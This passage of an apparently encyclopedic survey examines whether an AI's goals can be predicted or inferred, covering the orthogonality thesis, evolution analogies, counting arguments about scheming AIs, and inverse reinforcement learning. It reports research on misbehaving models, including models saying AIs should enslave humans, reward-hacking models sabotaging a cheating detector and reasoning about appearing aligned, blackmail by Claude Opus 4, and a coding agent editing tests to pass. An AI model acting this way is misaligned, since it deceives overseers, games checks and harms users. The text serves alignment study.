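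Shanahan nevertheless thinks that people can say something about such a mind. Any being that investigates the world, including a superhuman AI, must distinguish how things seem from how they are. He speculates that the AI might then give up the idea of a self divided from the rest of the world, an idea he blames for philosophical confusion and the fear of death. He also warns that the kindly AI and the psychopathic AI of fiction are both human stereotypes. His proposal may be wrong, but he reached it by asking what any investigator would need rather than by imagining himself as the machine.

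The lion is also a poor example of unknowable goals. A zookeeper who couldn't understand a lion's speech would still know that it wanted meat, and could predict what it would do at feeding time. Wittgenstein's remark is a stronger reason to doubt that we would understand what a goal means to the creature that has it than to doubt that we could tell what the goal is.

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is about a different kind of ignorance. Many bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their cries. A person can imagine flying in the dark and sleeping upside down, but Nagel says this shows only what it would be like for a person to live as a bat. He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he thought he could not learn this from the physical facts, at least as science now describes them.

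A biologist can know what a bat wants without answering Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. A bat hunting a moth will turn when the moth turns, whatever the echoes feel like. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider treats an AI's goals and its experience as separate problems. She suggests that a superintelligence might have no experience at all, because consciousness in humans is associated with new tasks that need attention, and a system that had mastered everything would have few of those. If she is right, there would be nothing it is like to be that system, but people could still ask what it was trying to do.

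Schneider sees one connection between an AI's consciousness and its goals. A conscious AI might value humans because it recognised that they were conscious too. Learning about its experience could then help us understand its goals, but we can have good evidence about those goals without knowing what it experiences.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a machine that starts out unlike us need not become more like us as it gets more intelligent. Even a very intelligent machine might not work out what is worth wanting and come to want it, so people could predict little about its goals from its intelligence alone.

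Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His thesis is about what is possible, and he doesn't claim that all goals are equally likely or that engineers could easily install the one they want.

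Bostrom's basic argument is that an agent can use the same planning skill to pursue any goal. He finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But he says his claim could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom also separates intelligence from full rationality, since someone like Parfit's imagined man who disregards pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational and still plan brilliantly.

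Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that highly intelligent agents could exist with almost any final goal. He says the thesis is false if taken literally to mean any goal at all, so he excludes two kinds. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient. He also excludes unmanageably complex goals, because an agent can't function if writing down its goal would take five planets' worth of material.

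One of Armstrong's arguments starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but that no real computer could run. He imagines giving such an agent a goal and unlimited resources, and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no intelligent machine could have that goal must hold that the agent would fail, and that a human society would fail even if it tried for a million years.

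Another argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that correctly answers questions about what would happen. A less intelligent agent with some goal *G* could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the action that best achieves *G*. Together, the agent and the oracle would be a superintelligent system with goal *G*. Any superintelligence must be able to foresee consequences, and Armstrong finds it hard to believe that this ability would serve only a few special goals.

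Armstrong concedes that he hasn't proved the thesis for agents that people could build. For those agents, he defends the weaker claim that knowing an agent is highly intelligent tells us very little about its final goals. Even this weaker claim means that we can't infer good or familiar values from intelligence. Neither claim implies that a particular AI's goals are impossible to discover. Bostrom says that the thesis does not make agents unpredictable, and he expects agents with different final goals to share many instrumental ones.

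### Would rational agents come to agree?

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) thinks that the separation between intelligence and goals may not hold for complicated goals. His paper *Superintelligence as superethical* discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even this simple-sounding goal leaves many questions open, such as whether to count staples, or paperclips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

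But learning a final goal seems impossible. If the AI tests the goal against some further aim, that aim was already its final goal. If it has no standard to test against, any change to the goal is arbitrary. Petersen replies that the AI could use coherence as the standard, adjusting its beliefs and desires until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

He then argues that coherence would lead the AI towards ethics. A coherent agent has to plan jointly with its future selves. Software can copy and divide itself, so the AI would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goal. It would also see its human designers as earlier stages of the same project, and their goals as entangled with everyone else's. Making all these goals cohere would be very like ethical reasoning, and the AI would settle on making paperclips that people could use.

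Petersen thinks there is about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He makes an exception for simple goals that need no learning, such as making as many copies as possible of an object with an exactly specified alloy, shape and size. He acknowledges an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks that someone could be perfectly coherent while trying to maximise suffering.

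The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that an AI that knows its designers' goals will share them. People can learn that evolution gave them a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, yet feel no obligation to have more children. An AI could similarly understand why its designers wanted paperclips without caring about their reasons.

*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press' blog, gives a more general argument for convergence, which it attributes to followers of Immanuel Kant. They hold that some things are worth wanting, and that rational beings who learn more will come to want the same things. The essay accepts that a machine could be very efficient without being rational in this sense, but argues that an AI that was reliably friendly to humans would need to understand from the inside what it is to have goals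 that can succeed or fail. Such an AI would be a rational agent, so if the Kantians are right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. A reader's comment below the essay disputes this account of Kant, arguing that his moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end.

Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that all superintelligences would end up with the same few goals. An AI's designers would have goals of their own and would try to preserve them in whatever they built. For convergence to happen, every such attempt would have to fail, even those by designers who saw the problem coming. To suggest that greater ability wouldn't by itself change a machine's goals, he quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

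If convergence happened, people who had discovered one superintelligence's goals would know a lot about the others'. Predicting those goals would be harder. The essay suggests that superintelligences might understand the universe well enough to find a purpose in it, or a God, and that humans might not matter to either. Their goals would then be alike but hard for us to understand. Petersen's account would make prediction easier, because his superintelligence would build its values from human goals that people can already study.

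### Wasps and chess computers

People often predict the behaviour of creatures and machines that they can't empathise with. The nineteenth-century French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow and inspects the inside before dragging the cricket in. Fabre moved the cricket during the inspection some forty times, and each time the wasp pulled it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Nobody could have predicted this by imagining what a sensible person would do. Fabre later found wasps in another colony that stopped repeating the inspection after a few trials, so a prediction based on the first group would have failed for the second.

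Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost his first game against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 but won the match. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* quotes his explanation: "I could figure out its priorities and adjust my play." He adjusted by avoiding positions that gave the computer anything definite to aim at. Kasparov could work out Deep Blue's priorities even though it had no enthusiasm for chess that he could share.

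In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue stunned Garry Kasparov by giving up a pawn for a long-term advantage, which he had thought no computer would do. He lost the rematch in 1997. If Anyone Builds It calls his mistake about the pawn "mechanomorphism", the assumption that a machine will behave in a stereotypically mechanical way. Kasparov's theory of computers misled him much as empathy misled the magazine artists.

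These cases show that prediction doesn't require empathy, so alien goals aren't necessarily unknowable. They don't show that predicting an AI will be easy, because Fabre could repeat his experiment and Deep Blue's engineers had written its priorities into its program. Yudkowsky points out that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. He worried that researchers might instead assemble an AI from parts that happened to work and trust it without understanding the whole. Developers of language models can't rely on the chip engineers' method, because they don't use an understanding of a network's weights to choose them.

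### When people misread themselves

People also misunderstand their own motives. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), Nisbett and Wilson also found that people wrongly predict their own behaviour in the same circumstances in which they invent explanations for it.

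Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices with the everyday theories they would use to explain a stranger's. If so, even self-knowledge depends partly on theory, which is a further reason to doubt that people understand each other mainly by simulation. The stocking experiment also shows that simulation can fail between humans without anyone noticing, because someone imagining the choice would be unlikely to predict a preference for the right-hand side.

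A comparison between people and machines therefore shouldn't assume that human motives are transparent. But the passers-by were wrong only about why one pair seemed best to them, and nobody doubts that they were trying to choose the best pair. With an unfamiliar AI, an observer might be wrong about the aim itself. Because people don't fully understand human motives, it is reasonable to set a lower standard for understanding an AI's, but this doesn't make the AI any easier to understand.

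### What human text changes

The third step of the argument applies better to an AI built from scratch than to a language model. Language models have no human body or evolutionary history, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. To predict that text well, a network has to learn a great deal about why people do things. Bostrom's suggestion that a digital copy of a brain might inherit the original's motives gives this reply some support, although text captures much less of a person than a copied brain would. Text records what people chose to write, including lies and fiction, but not the mechanisms that led them to write it.

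The reply shows that a language model has human concepts and may have goals that people could describe in ordinary words. It also gives reason to think human-like motives are more likely in such a model than in a system that had never encountered human culture. It does not show whether later training keeps or replaces those motives.

How a model talks is weaker evidence than it seems. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model has human-like motives, and *S* the observation that it talks as though it does. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

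P(*S* given *H*) / P(*S* given not-*H*).

Training on human text makes human-sounding speech likely whether or not *H* is true, so the ratio is close to 1 and the speech is weak evidence. If a machine that had never encountered human language began to describe loneliness, that would be much stronger evidence. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, which makes the speech even less informative.

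In a person, fluent talk about feelings usually comes with the rest of a human mind. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel warn against expecting AI to follow such patterns, and describe systems that surpass people in some domains and fall below them in others. Their warning is about abilities, but it seems to apply to motives too. For instance, the model that picked up useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' grids need not have done so for a human player's reasons.

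Machine-sounding speech would also be weak evidence of alien motives, since developers can train a model to sound flat and formal as easily as warm. If a model claims to be curious, an observer would learn more from what it looks up when its task doesn't require any research than from how it talks.

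## Can an AI's goals be predicted from the way it was trained?

Developers know what text a model learns from, what tasks it practises on and how its answers are scored. If its goals followed from these in some regular way, developers could predict them before training.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers cannot predict an AI's goals from its training. They call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict", in a passage that *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes. Elsewhere in the book they write that the link between training and preferences is "possibly not predictable in principle", and perhaps so chaotic that repeating the same training would give different preferences. These claims are about forecasts and do not cover what people could discover once the AI was running.

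*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to...*, a companion page to the book, illustrates the book's basic argument with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours, its owner's approving looks or, most likely, a mixture. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, so an observer can't tell from the painted barn which ones the AI has. But they would lead to different behaviour if the AI became much more intelligent or could choose its own surroundings.

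### From nuts to sucralose

The main support for this view is an analogy with evolution. Genes spread when their carriers leave more descendants, whatever the carriers' reasons for acting. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how squirrels came to store nuts. They evolved an urge to hide nuts, which helped them survive the winter. In theory, a squirrel could instead store food as part of a deliberate plan to have descendants, but that would take a brain that understands winter, eating and mating. Mutation could produce the urge much more easily, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any such brain existed.

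Human appetite has a similar history. Sweet food was usually nutritious, so genes that made sugar taste good helped people reproduce, even though they knew nothing about nutrition. People came to desire a *proxy*, something that went along with reproductive success in their environment.

The proxy stopped reliably leading to reproductive success when people learned to change those conditions. They invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies no calories, and contraception, which allows sex without children. Learning about evolution didn't change what they wanted. *IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the book's arguments and the replies to them, retells a fable in which two aliens try to predict how humans will behave. One expects humans to eat only nutritious food and to have sex only for offspring. The other correctly expects them to have a collection of drives that merely correlate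 with reproduction.

Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Both strengthen whatever produces a good score. They think this is partly why chatbots flatter people. Training often rewarded flattery, and the models seem to have acquired something like the squirrel's urge instead of a wish to help. A more intelligent AI with new options would satisfy its proxies in ways nobody planned, as people did with sucralose.

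To test how much people care about their own genetic success, Yudkowsky asked in an online poll whether they would pay $1 to have a million children around the world born with one of their chromosomes, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children. More than 1,500 people answered, and 49% said no. If Anyone Builds It advises against taking the result too seriously, because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and Yudkowsky's followers are not a representative sample.

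The analogy leaves room for some foresight, since the second alien was right about the kind of drives humans would have. As *And it was surprisingly good* retells the argument, aliens who knew human biology could have predicted a craving for fat, sugar and salt, but not ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits the description just as well. A commenter on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes* thinks even ice cream was foreseeable, because people were bound to mass-produce food from animals that are easy to farm, which rules out bears. Falk Lieder, commenting on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, also disputes the claim that ice cream, sucralose and contraception would have been hard to predict, though both commenters already knew the outcome.

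*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* raises a different objection, that sucralose moves people closer to evolution's target. Where sugar is cheap and plentiful, avoiding its calories may well be good for them. Contraception is a better example, since people use it to have fewer children.

### Where gradient training differs

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, of the AI company Mechanize, accept that evolution and gradient descent both make repeated small adjustments towards some objective, but they think the likeness ends there. They argue that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that acts. Quintin Pope argues similarly in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution shaped a learning process,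 which in turn shaped the person, while developers shape the whole system directly.

Barnett and colleagues therefore compare gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. Someone who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. Barnett and colleagues conclude that "you do get what you train for", but the comparison supports a weaker conclusion. Medieval merchants who accepted the Church's ban on usury also devised contracts to get around it, and someone who knew only what the merchants had learned as children would not have predicted those contracts.

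Unlike evolution, developers can watch a model in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and then train it again, as the philosopher Will MacAskill points out in a review of the book. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a closer analogy. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the situations humans now encounter. Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that breeders don't then give their animals vastly more options, and that gaining those options is what separated sex from reproduction in humans.

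In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one speaker grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lesson. He says evolution is the only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. But one example can show only that selecting for one thing may produce a desire for another. It is weak evidence of how often this happens under a different process, or how far the result will be from what the developers wanted.

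The suggestion that training is chaotic is easier to test, and the limited evidence leans against it. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that separately trained networks represent their data so similarly that, after a simple conversion, part of one network can work with part of another. They did not study goals. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the preference rankings of large models grow more alike is more directly about goals, and it also leans against the suggestion.

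Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory explains behaviour only after the fact. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, draws its evidence for strange drives from unusual cases, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail. Barnett and colleagues answer that every behaviour it lists, including blackmail, is human, not alien. The theory does predict that training will produce drives nobody intended and that these will appear in unfamiliar conditions. But it doesn't specify the drives, so nearly any odd behaviour would fit it, and a developer could not use it to decide what to look for.

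### Counting the goals that fit

The barn example suggests a general argument about probability. Many goals would have earned a high score in training, but the developers intended very few of them, so the AI probably has one of the others. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, sets out a version of this *counting argument* for schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training only because doing so serves some ulterior purpose. Almost any long-term purpose could give an AI a reason to do that, while an AI with no ulterior purpose needs a fairly specific goal to score well. The models that training might produce therefore include "more" schemers than non-schemers.

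How much a count tells us depends on how likely each goal was to begin with. Let *p*(*g*) be the probability that this kind of training gives a network the goal *g*, before anyone takes its score into account. The probability of the intended goal *g*\*, given a high score, is then

P(*g*\* given a high score) = *p*(*g*\*) / Σ *p*(*g*),

where the sum covers every goal that would have scored well. If a thousand goals fit and all are equally likely, the intended one has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If training makes the intended goal 9,000 times as likely as each of the others, its probability is about 90%, although the count hasn't changed.

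Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the argument treats the possibilities as equally likely without justification. They apply the same reasoning to a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Functions that get the 992 examples right and nearly everything else wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly, so by this reasoning the network should memorise its examples and fail on new problems. In practice, networks learn to solve problems they were not trained on.

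Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Many of these networks were close to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training still reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Philosophers call the faulty assumption the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, and someone draws a straight line at random from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of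 the triangle is 1/3 if they choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if they choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if they choose its midpoint at random. Choosing a line or a goal "at random" has no definite meaning until someone describes the process that chooses it.

A commenter on that essay replies that almost any sensible way of dividing up the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share, unless someone builds a preference for them into the description. The essay's author answers that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would make an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, a more moderate view than Belrose and Pope's. This view seems right, because a count is a reason to ask what in the training process would favour the intended goal, but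 it is no longer persuasive once someone can answer that question.

One common answer is that training favours simple functions, which would explain why networks learn to add. But a bias towards simplicity need not favour the goal developers intended. *IABIED Book Review* points out that evolution gave humans aversions to pain and hunger, which are much simpler than a concern for genetic fitness. Similarly, "win the rater's approval" may be a simpler goal than "do what is good for the user". Carlsmith warns that people who argue from simplicity are often vague about what they mean by it. One definition is the length of the code needed to write an algorithm, but nobody has shown that gradient descent minimises that length. Belrose and Pope add that if "simple" just means "likely to come out of training", calling a goal simple does not explain why training would produce it.

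Their own evidence is also limited. An unseen addition problem is still an addition problem, and a developer can check the answer, whereas the worry about goals concerns situations that differ in kind from anything in training. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. Selection could not favour one aim over the other, since the dots in the frog's world were mostly flies. They reply that selection only has to produce behaviour that is right in the situations a frog is likely to meet. That is enough in the frog's usual surroundings, but the difference matters if someone flicks a lead pellet past it. They acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns in a model's training data will prevail when conditions change.

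### The agent that ran past the coin

In the best-known experiment on this question, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles competently, but it was using its skills for something other than reaching the coin.

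*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had warned of this kind of failure, in which a system could learn a proxy that training cannot distinguish from the intended goal. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in the same paper as the first, tested a prediction made in 2019 by Matthew Barnett, later one of the critics at Mechanize. Barnett had proposed a maze in which an agent needs keys to open chests. He expected an agent trained where keys were scarce to start valuing keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues built the maze and trained an agent in it. When they gave it many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

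They also found that putting the coin in a random place in about 2% of CoinRun's training levels was enough to make the agent much more likely to go for it. Countless peculiar goals would have fitted those levels as well as seeking the coin did, so counting the goals that fit the training would not have led anyone to expect such a small change to work. But this remedy depends on knowing which two goals to separate, and the researchers knew that they had always put the coin on the right. A developer who trains a language model on millions of varied tasks doesn't have a list of everything that happened to accompany a high score.

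### Insecure code and villainous answers

Training language models has produced results that were much harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering a request for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected open questions, it gave answers they judged misaligned about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, or recommended something dangerous to a bored user. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a version trained on secure code gave such answers.

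In another comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The misaligned answers disappeared. *Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment* suggests that the intent a response seems to express is what spreads to other situations. Hiding a flaw from someone who trusts you looks malicious in a way that supplying one to a teacher who asked for it does not.

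Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the original finding was published considered it highly unexpected. Their own experiments showed that the effect was not limited to training on computer code. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports had similar effects, with misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect. By then researchers could expect a new set of subtly harmful examples to have broad effects, but they had learned this from earlier experiments rather than from a theory of training.

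All these experiments used examples that someone had chosen because they were bad. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examined whether the same thing could happen during ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

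The model's scores on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply at the point in training when it learned to cheat. In 12% of runs where the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. About half of its responses to simple questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so someone who had only chatted with it would have misjudged it.

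The researchers looked for this spread because Betley and colleagues' work had given them reason to expect it. They also tried a remedy that follows from the classroom comparison. If cheating spreads to other misbehaviour because it looks malicious, then telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable should stop the spread. When they did this, the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This tests the explanation better than the original results do, because someone with a different theory might well have expected permission to cheat to make everything worse.

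### Selecting a character

Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, puts these findings into a general account of training. Of the many characters that a network can play, later training makes some more likely to appear as the assistant, because each training example serves as evidence about what sort of character is speaking. If *c* is a character, the idea resembles Bayes' rule:

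P(*c* given the answers) is proportional to P(*c*) × P(the answers given *c*).

A character who hides flaws in a user's code is more likely to be malicious than kind, so training a model on such code favours characters who would also talk about enslaving humans. A kind character would write the same code for a security class, so training on code written for that purpose favours neither malicious nor kind characters.

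The published account came after the experiments it explains. To use it to forecast a new model's goals, a developer would have to know how probable each character was at the start and how each would behave, and nobody can supply that information. For example, a well-meaning but unskilled programmer might also write insecure code. That character might have seemed just as likely as a malicious one before the experiment, and a model that only became incompetent would have attracted little attention. Anthropic also leaves open whether the assistant's character accounts for everything the network tends to do.

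Both sides of the dispute about evolution can find support in the persona account. The misaligned answers sound like a film villain's, which fits Barnett and colleagues' view that AI misbehaviour is the same kind of thing as human misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that experts failed to predict those answers. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but deny that an AI will therefore pursue love or kindness as people understand those words. None of the experiments settles that, because all of them tested models on questions and tasks that people already understood.

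### Forecasts made before training

A few researchers have tried to predict how a set of training data will change a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified the patterns of internal activity that accompanied three traits (malice, flattery and making things up) in two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. Before training the models further, they measured how strongly the new examples showed each pattern compared with the model's own natural responses. The difference predicted how far the trait would shift after training, and it identified troublesome examples that a filter using another language model had missed. The method predicts only changes to an existing model, and only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

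Some researchers had speculated that stories about treacherous AIs might teach models to behave treacherously. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate from 45% to 9%. The difference shrank after later training but didn't vanish. So researchers correctly predicted from the content of the training text which way the models' behavior would shift, but not by how much, and their prediction was about a general tendency to misbehave rather than any particular goal.

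Reading the training data is not always enough to predict what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that didn't fit a strict format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. The effect generally failed when the two models came from different starting networks. Now that the effect is known, a developer could predict the result by knowing where the numbers came from, but not by reading the numbers alone, since nothing in them refers to owls.

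## Can an AI's goals be inferred from its behaviour?

People can watch what an AI does and try to infer its goals. Researchers call the formal version of this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, and looks for a *policy* (a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation) that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and works back to the reward function, which formally represents the agent's goals.

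Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000 and showed that infinitely many reward functions can fit one policy. Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a fork every morning, and its depot is on the left. It may be maximising a reward of 1 for reaching the depot, or a reward of 10, or a reward for turning left. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every action is then as good as any other.

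Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since changing the scale of the rewards changes none of the robot's choices. An observer can resolve some of the rest by changing the environment, for example by moving the depot to the right and seeing whether the robot follows it. With enough different environments, the observer could tell apart all the reward functions that lead to different choices, but only if the robot always does what is best by its own reward function.

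Real agents make mistakes, so researchers often assume that an agent is noisily rational. This means the probability that it takes an action *a* is proportional to e^*V*(*a*), where *V*(*a*) is the value of the action to the agent. The agent is then most likely to choose the best action, and less likely to make a serious mistake than a minor one. This assumption works for a robot that occasionally takes a wrong turn. But if the robot takes the same wrong turn every day because its map is out of date, researchers using this method will infer that it prefers that route. Some researchers have inferred an agent's preferences together with a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, but they had to decide in advance which bias to look for.

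### Any reward fits any policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how rational the agent is. They divide the agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

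For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof of this theorem uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given. More observation would not reveal the agent's reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict everything the agent will do in that environment.

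Suppose the coding agent from *ImpossibleBench* encounters a test that contradicts its specification, and can either edit the test or report it. It always edits the test. A sensible explanation might be that the agent aims to do what its user wants, but wrongly believes that the user wants a finished job when the user actually wants the test reported. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit the behaviour equally well.

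| Explanation | Reward for editing | Reward for reporting | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0 | 1 | Seeks the higher reward but misjudges what the user wants |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Edits, whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The greedy explanation is that the agent likes editing tests and acts on that preference perfectly rationally. The anti-greedy explanation is that it hates editing tests and always does what it hates most. The indifferent explanation is that it wants nothing and edits tests by reflex.

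These differences matter to anyone who wants to change the agent or give it what it wants, but not to someone who only needs to know that it will edit the test. If the sensible explanation is right, the agent would start reporting faulty tests once a developer corrected its misjudgement about users, whereas on the greedy explanation it made no such misjudgement and would go on editing tests.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a helper that tries to serve the agent's goals. They measure its failure by *regret*, the gap between the best score possible under the agent's true reward function and the score the helper achieves. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits everything it has observed would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

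### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle would help infer goals from behaviour. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

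Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so any explanation that fits the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each degenerate explanation is the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "award one point for doing this, then take the action with the most points", so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

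A sensible explanation probably needs to be longer, because it must also say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Even someone who knew everything a person would ever do would still have to settle many such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their case a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

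Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse all the rewards in the sensible explanation and have the planner reverse them again before choosing, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour. But it describes an agent that wants the opposite of what we supposed and consistently fails to get it. This explanation is hardly longer than the original, so we cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether someone wants to be healthy or ill.

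The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The results hold for languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code. Choosing a language because it makes the sensible explanation short would assume the answer.

### What the theorem means for AI

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn people's preferences by watching them. But their theorem covers any agent whose rationality is unknown, so it also applies to people watching an AI or each other.

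People nevertheless judge one another's desires, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation. They call them *normative assumptions*. One example is Davidson's principle of charity, which assumes that a creature is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. Such a creature would not keep doing what it most hated, so the principle rules out the anti-greedy explanation.

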